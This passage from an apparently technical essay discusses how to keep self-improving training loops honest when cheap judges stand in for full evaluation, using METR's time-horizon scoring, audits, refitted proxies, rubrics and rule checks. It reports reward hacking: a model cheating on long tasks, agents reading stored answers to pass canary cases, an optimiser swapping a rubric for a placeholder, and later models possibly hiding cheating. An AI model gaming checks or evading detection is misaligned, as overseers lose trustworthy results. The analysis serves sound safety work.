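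| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The range is so wide partly because the success rate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails three without cheating and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded and 70% if cheating counts as success. Each rule therefore gives a different estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Because the suite has few long tasks, even a modest change in the success rate can change that estimate greatly.

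None of the three rules recovers the model's real ability. Counting cheats as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but here it left no data at all for several of the most informative long ones. METR considers none of the numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model was not far beyond its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

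An automatic loop has to apply a rule like this to every self-edit it tests. If it counts cheats as successes, it will keep the agents that cheat best. If it counts them as failures, it will still keep agents whose cheating went undetected, along with the honest ones, and repeated selection could make undetected cheaters more common. METR has a similar worry about future models. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly easy to see, which METR finds somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour. If later models show much less cheating, METR could become more concerned, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

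## Combining cheap scores with full evaluation

A search tends to exploit errors in the score it relies on. Most remedies therefore rely mainly on a quick score and use a limited number of full tests, or another independent check, to reduce the harm from its errors.

### Screening before testing

In screening, the judge reads every self-edit and the system fully tests only those with the highest scores. (The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged tests follow the same idea, with a short benchmark run in place of the judge.)

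In the earlier example, the judge has ρ = 0.5 and the full test has a reliability of 0.8. We assume here that their errors are unrelated. The proposer writes 20 lists for a passage, the judge picks five, and the system keeps the one that scores best on the full test.

1. The five highest of 20 judge scores are on average 1.21 standard deviations above the mean. With ρ = 0.5, the five lists have an average true value 0.5 × 1.21σ ≈ 0.61σ above the mean.
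2. The five still differ from each other. The judge's scores account for only a quarter of the variance in true value (0.5²), and selection shrinks that quarter to about 0.24 of its former size. The remaining variance is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.81, which gives a standard deviation of 0.90σ.
3. The test is as noisy as before. A reliability of 0.8 implies a noise variance of 1/0.8² − 1 ≈ 0.56, so among these five lists the reliability is 0.90/√(0.81 + 0.56) ≈ 0.77.
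4. Picking the best test result of five adds 0.77 × 0.90σ × 1.16 ≈ 0.80σ.

The total is about 1.4σ, compared with 0.93σ from judging 20 lists alone or testing five alone. The calculation is approximate because it treats the true values of the five lists as normally distributed, although selection leaves them slightly skewed.

| Lists tested, out of 20 | Expected gain | Computation, in readings |
|---|---|---|
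| None (the judge picks) | 0.93σ | 40 |
| 2 | 1.20σ | 80–100 |
| 5 | 1.41σ | 140–190 |
| 10 | 1.48σ | 240–340 |
| All 20 (no judge needed) | 1.49σ | 420–620 |

Testing only the judge's top five lists gives about 94% of the gain from testing all 20, for about a third of the computation. Reaching the same gain, 1.41σ, would take 16 lists using tests alone, or about 250 using the judge alone.

This depends on a fairly reliable test. If the reliability is only a third, which is possible for SEAL, screening gains about 0.92σ, no more than using the judge alone. Here it is a mistake to discard the judge's score once the test results arrive, because a weighted average of the two scores would raise the gain to about 1.0σ. With the more reliable test, averaging adds almost nothing.

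Screening also can't recover a good self-edit that the judge ranks too low. If five essay-like lists such as list A score above list B, nobody tests list B, so the judge's mistake doesn't show up in the results.

Judging more candidates can make this worse. Suppose again that one self-edit in a hundred gets a perfect score by a fluke. Among 600 candidates there would be about six flukes, usually enough to fill all five places. Using the tests to choose among five such ordinary self-edits would still gain 0.93σ, while the judge's own choice would gain almost nothing.

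### Random audits

An audit runs the full evaluation on a random sample of self-edits in each round, including ones the judge rejected, to check whether the judge still works. Tracking both the gap between the judge's scores and the true rewards and their correlation within passages is useful, because either can get worse without the other.

Suppose that the judge accepts 70% of the lists in every round while the share that actually improve the model falls from 60% to 50%. The gap then rises from 10 points to 20. The judge reads every list, so its pass rate is known exactly, and the audits only have to estimate the share of successes. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of audits must be about

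(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)².

| Fall in the share of successes | Audits, if the earlier share is known | Audits per round, if both shares are estimates | Time for the known-share case at SEAL's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | 600 | 1,210 | 4.8 hours |
| 60% to 50% | 150 | 305 | 1.2 hours |
| 60% to 40% | 37 | 76 | 18 minutes |
| 60% to 30% | 16 | 33 | 8 minutes |

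A small audit can therefore catch a collapse but not a slow decline. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If each round has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in twenty rounds is 64%. Cutting the chance to 0.25% per round keeps the total near 5%, but detecting a 20-point fall then takes about 80 audits instead of 37.

The judge's scores can reduce these numbers somewhat. If its verdicts correlate with the test results at r, using its verdicts on all the lists to correct the estimate from the audited lists can cut the variance to as little as 1 − r² times its original value. With r = 0.4, this saves up to 16% of the audits. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park et al., 2025) presents a method of this kind, with finite-sample guarantees, that adjusts its reliance on the judge and reverts to ordinary evaluation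 when the judge is too inaccurate. The paper's experiments covered choices such as which prompt to use, not repeated training against the judge.

A sample of one list from each of 100 passages can't be used to measure the correlation within passages, because it has no two lists for the same passage to compare. The auditor should instead pick passages at random and test all five lists for each. With ρ = 0.5 and a reliability of 0.8, the measured correlation starts at 0.4. Detecting a fall to zero takes about 10 passages, or 50 tests, and detecting a fall to 0.2 takes about 33 passages, or 165 tests. Those 165 tests would equal two-thirds of the self-edits in a normal SEAL round, but less than 1% of the 21,600 that a fast judge could score in the same six hours.

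Auditing only the lists that the judge accepts biases the results, though it saves computation because the system may test those lists anyway. Suppose that 40 out of 100 lists help the model, and that the judge accepts 50, of which 30 help. Over all the lists, the judge's pass rate is 50% and the success rate is 40%, a gap of 10 points. Among the accepted lists, the rates are 100% and 60%, so the gap appears to be 40 points. The audit also leaves out the 10 helpful lists that the judge rejected.

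The judge's correlation with true value also falls from ρ = 0.5 across all lists to only about 0.27 among the top quarter by judge score, because the scores in that quarter vary so little.

Reusing the test results that picked the winner also creates a bias in the judge's favour. The best of five tested lists scores about 1.45σ above average, but its true advantage is only 0.93σ. The rest is luck, which a new test with different seeds and questions would remove.

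A compromise is to test all the lists the judge scores highest plus a random 5% of the others, and to count each random one 20 times in the averages. The screening tests then also contribute to an unbiased audit, although the heavily weighted results make it noisier.

### Refitting the proxy

When an audit flags a possible problem, the developer can stop training or return to an earlier proposer. The developer can also retrain the proxy on the new test results. However, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that developers usually train reward models once and then use them as fixed scorers.

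The best-documented version of refitting comes from outside language models. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Reward Modeling for Expensive-to-Evaluate Systems* (Su, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called AdaReMo on three problems: designing molecules that bind to a protein, choosing whom to isolate in an epidemic, and planning the layout of a neighbourhood. A precise evaluation in these problems takes 8.6 to 15.2 seconds, about a third to half as long as SEAL's inner loop.

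AdaReMo runs two processes side by side. In the fast one, an agent proposes solutions and learns from the rewards that a small neural network predicts for them. In the slow one, several simulators precisely evaluate a sample of the agent's recent solutions. Every few iterations, the system trains the network on these results. The network only has to be accurate for the kind of solution the agent is currently proposing.

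Su and colleagues saved copies of the network at iterations 100, 300 and 500 of the molecule experiment. Each copy had an average error below 0.8% on molecules from around its own iteration and above 37.5% on molecules from outside that range. This is unusually direct evidence that a proxy can be very accurate on data like its training data but too inaccurate to use a few hundred iterations later.

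When the system refitted the network after every iteration, it had too few new evaluations to learn from, and the agent had still not converged after 300 iterations. Waiting too long between refits let the network lag behind the agent, and performance fell by 5.7%.

Su and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 1,000 times and a 14.6% improvement over the best existing methods. The speed-up is plausible for a single score, since the network takes milliseconds and a simulator takes seconds, but a whole project won't finish 1,000 times sooner because the simulators keep running throughout. Comparing results after the same training time is more useful. On that basis, AdaReMo's molecules scored over 17.6% better than those from a method that waited for precise evaluations. The improvements in final quality vary by measure. The share of molecules above a reference score rose by 17% to 20% relative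 to the best competitor, while the average score of the top 5% rose by only 2% to 3%, which is within the variation between runs.

*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier system that also updated its reward model during training, and reports speed-ups of up to 3,000 times. Neither result transfers directly to self-edits, for two reasons. First, a self-edit's full reward changes with the model, whereas a molecule's binding score is fixed, so old evaluations of molecules stay correct even when they become less relevant. Second, data is scarcer for self-edits. It would take four SEAL rounds to supply the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed, and the oldest comparisons would describe an outdated version of the model.

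Refitting also misses the same errors as screening. If all the new data comes from self-edits that the current proxy scores highly, refitting will correct scores that were too high but not those that were too low. The random part of an audit supplies data on self-edits that the proxy underrated.

### Rubrics that change with the model

Changing a judge's rubric can change how it scores answers without retraining it. The workshop abstract *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics* describes a system in which a model learns to write both answers and the rubrics for scoring them, while a small judge stays frozen. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version more fully.

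One 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, writes both the answers and the rubrics, using different prompts. It writes each rubric from the question alone. The judge sees the question, the rubric and one answer, and returns a score between 0 and 1. For 50 steps, the model trains to write answers that score well. For the next 50, it trains to write rubrics that make the judge score the better of two answers higher, with a bonus for using the correct format.

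No human labels which answer in a pair is better, so the system mainly compares a current answer with one from 20 to 100 steps earlier and treats the newer one as better.

The rubrics became more specific as training went on. For a problem about the largest area a shape can have with a perimeter of 48, the trained model's rubric gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was 144. The judge then only has to look for a number, which even a weak model can do. A similar rubric for the Halden Bridge would check whether a list names Marta Lind and gives 1902 as the year of the flood.

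| Source of the reward | Average on twelve benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Co-evolved rubrics | 69.3% |
| Rubrics learned first, then frozen | 68.0–68.3% |
| Rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B | 67.5% |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 66.7% |
| Skywork-RM-V2, a fixed reward model | 59.7% |

The fixed reward model was by far the best at picking the preferred answer on a standard test of judges (86.4%, compared with 46.0% for the co-evolved rubrics), but it produced the worst policy. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with overoptimisation. The result is also a strong reason not to choose a judge by its score on a fixed set of examples.

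About 90% of the co-evolved rubrics' average lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one programming benchmark, HumanEval+. On AlpacaEval, the only test of open-ended writing, the co-evolved rubrics did worse than both sets of prompted rubrics, at 42.2% against 45.5% and 45.9%. Lists of implications are closer to open-ended writing than to programming. The comparison also omits the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much any of these rewards improved the model.

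The effect of the judge's size is also uncertain. The workshop abstract reports an average of 70.0% with a frozen judge of 0.6 billion parameters, slightly above the main system's 69.5%. In the later paper, a judge of the same size gives 67.9%, compared with 69.3% for one with 1.7 billion parameters and 69.0% for one with 14 billion. These results don't contradict each other, because the two versions used different rewards for the rubrics, but a small judge no longer looks like an advantage. Both sets of results suggest that a good rubric can make up for a weak judge.

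The main weakness is the assumption that newer answers are better. If the model starts to exploit the judge, its newer answers may be worse, and the rubrics will come to reward whatever changed. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, later answers were longer and less accurate. Occasional full tests could confirm which answer in a pair is better before the system trains on that pair.

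### Making the judge answer first

A rubric that contains the expected answer commits the judge to that answer before it reads the candidate. Zhou tested this as a remedy for self-judging on GSM8K, with the same 4-billion-parameter model as the judge in every case below.

| Type of judge | What the judge sees | What it has to do | Wrong answers it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Question and proposed answer | Score the proposed answer | 91% |
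| Recompute | Question and proposed answer | Work out the answer and reject if unsure | 72% |
| Commit first | Question and proposed answer | Write down its own answer, then compare | 1.2% |
| Blind | Question only | Solve the problem; a match counts as a pass | About 1% |

The answers came from the model after self-play had made its mistakes more convincing. The recompute and commit-first judges received the same information, so the large difference between them suggests that the proposed answer influenced the judge's calculation. Zhou calls this anchoring and the remedy a de-anchored reward.

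The blind judge passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake by itself, so it can't pass wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of about 7%. The limit assumes that the judge works independently, and a judge that shares the proposer's misconceptions could come close to it.

Zhou then used the blind judge's verdict as the reward in the self-play loop. In three runs, the judge passed none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts its true error rate on such answers below about 1% with 95% confidence. The new reward prevented a false improvement, but the model's accuracy stayed roughly flat, at least over two rounds.

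The set-up also favoured the remedy, because the model answered with reasoning switched off, while the judge could reason through the problems. In ordinary training, a model that writes and judges with the same ability would have less to gain. In Zhou's programming test, committing first reduced the gap for the best of 16 programs from 0.38 to 0.23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong.

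The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, and lists of implications don't have them. A judge could still write down the designer, the dates and the material from the passage before reading a list, then check the list against those notes. That should catch false claims, but it wouldn't show which of two accurate lists the model would learn more from.

### Rules that overrule the judge

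Fixed rules can detect some failures without any judgment. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system called PROCTOR, which rewrites the prompts of agents that review contracts and other documents. A language model reviews each proposed change, but fixed rules can also reject a change, and the reviewer can't overrule them.

The rule-based checks limit the number of edits and examples in each change, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and test whether the new prompt still produces output in the required format. A change that passes both these checks and the reviewer goes into the prompt. The system then runs the new prompt on the training cases and removes the change if the pass rate falls.

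An early failure shows why such rules help, since a format check would have prevented it. The optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The evaluation code silently recorded each missing rating as 3 out of 5. Because the reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the judge's average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

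Wahi also adds canary cases, which are test cases that no honest agent can pass. One contract benchmark contained such a case by accident, because its reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that found the stored answers passed even this case and scored 100%, which revealed the leak. Without access to the files, one of these agents scored 68.1%.

Over about fifty rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals:

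- six changes that lowered the measured pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%
- three that told the agent to use files or commands
- two with too many examples
- the placeholder rubric
- the canary case.

Nearly half of these came from full evaluation, which means running the new prompt and measuring the result. Wahi reports that the system had promoted the placeholder rubric and a person caught it, so that case isn't evidence that the rules work. There was also no comparison run without the rules, so it's hard to say how much they improved the final prompts.

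Similar rules for self-edits would take almost no computation. A limit on the learning rate might have prevented the 4.4% accuracy in Cheong and colleagues' experiment. Another rule could reject any list containing a year that isn't in the passage, though it would also reject correct inferences about dates. Rules like these only catch failures someone has anticipated, and list A would pass all of these rules.

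### Training without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues remove the judge from training. Their method, rubric-guided self-distillation, relies on a model answering better when it can see the rubric. In their tests, seeing the rubric raised four models' scores by 43 to 46 points on medical questions and 31 to 35 points on science questions.

The method trains the model to write as if it had seen the rubric. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question without the rubric. A frozen copy, the teacher, is given the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. The student therefore gets feedback on every part of its answer, rather than the single score a judge would give.

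The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning on scores from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.4 graded the final answers in both cases. The rows on claims come from an additional check of one 7-billion-parameter model, in which a language model listed and verified the medical claims in each answer.

| | With a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain in medicine | 5.9 points | 6.1 points |
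| Average gain in science | 4.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Answers per question in each pass over the data | 16 | 1 |
| Judge calls during training | 1.0 million (medicine), 1.6 million (science) | None |
| Claims per medical answer (15.8 before training) | 38.4 | 25.8 |
| Share of claims that are false (30.5% before training) | 45.1% | 35.1% |

The gains are too close to tell apart, since most configurations ran only once, and Rezaei and colleagues describe them as on par. The difference in false claims is larger. Multiplying the last two rows gives about 17 false claims per answer with the judge and 9 with self-distillation, up from 5 before training. Removing the judge therefore avoided much of the increase but not all, perhaps because the rubric still favours answers that include more material.

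A better judge can change how reinforcement learning compares with self-distillation. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, reinforcement learning matched self-distillation on medical questions (36.7 against 36.8) and beat it on science questions (39.2 against 35.9). Self-distillation is also limited by the teacher's ability, and in practice students fall well short of that limit. In medicine they gained only about 20% of the benefit of seeing the rubric, and in science only 11%.

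A version for self-edits could show the teacher the test questions for a passage while the student sees only the passage. The student might then learn which facts tend to matter. But the teacher, like a judge, would be predicting which text helps a model learn, so someone would still have to train a model on the resulting lists and test it.

### When the check becomes the target

All of these methods depend on a check uncorrupted by the proxy. A serious objection is that if the check's results decide which self-edits, judges or proposers survive, the check also becomes a target, and repeated selection will favor candidates that exploit its errors too. This happens even with a "hidden" test if the developer looks at the results every day and keeps whatever does well.

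In an example from Wahi, a judge's prompt tuned on 15 code repositories agreed with the reference ratings on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, the judge agreed on only about 41% of the other 39. Part of the drop may be because people rated the 15 repositories and a model rated the rest.

Random noise alone can inflate the highest score. If a developer keeps the highest scorer of 20 equally good saved proposers, and any two of them give different results on 30% of SEAL's 974 test questions, the chosen proposer's score will exceed its true accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points on average. That is almost a third of the gain from SEAL's training.

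One reply is that the amount of selection matters. Choosing one of 20 saved proposers amounts to at most

log 20 − 19/20 ≈ 2.0 nats,

while the illustrative loop of 20 rounds against a fixed judge reached 31. A check that only decides when to stop also gives the proposer no information about which sentences to write. It can favour a lucky proposer, but it can't teach one to exploit the check step by step.

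Developers can also limit what the check reveals. PROCTOR never shows its optimiser the held-out cases and records only the overall pass rate on them. Wahi's best evidence that this works comes from a set of 100 cases, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged set often changed the result by one case. The training-side rules reveal more, because after a rejection the optimiser receives the reason and gets up to three attempts. Wahi acknowledges that such a loop can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task.

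New test material is a stronger defence. A loop like SEAL's can draw different passages for each audit, so a proposer that benefits from chance in one audit is unlikely to benefit again in the next. New passages do not fix a flaw in the test itself, however. If the grader ignores invented facts, as SEAL's does, it will ignore them on new passages too.

The objection is also weaker when the check's errors are small or random, because the goal is to select hard on a test that measures the right thing. The danger is consistent errors that a proposer can learn, and a full test usually has fewer of those than a judge. A sensible arrangement is to score every self-edit with the judge, a small share of them with the full reward, and only whole proposers with a separate hidden check, leaving one set of questions untouched until the final measurement. An agent that can edit its own evaluation code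 or find the stored answers could defeat this arrangement, even if the final check is rarely used.
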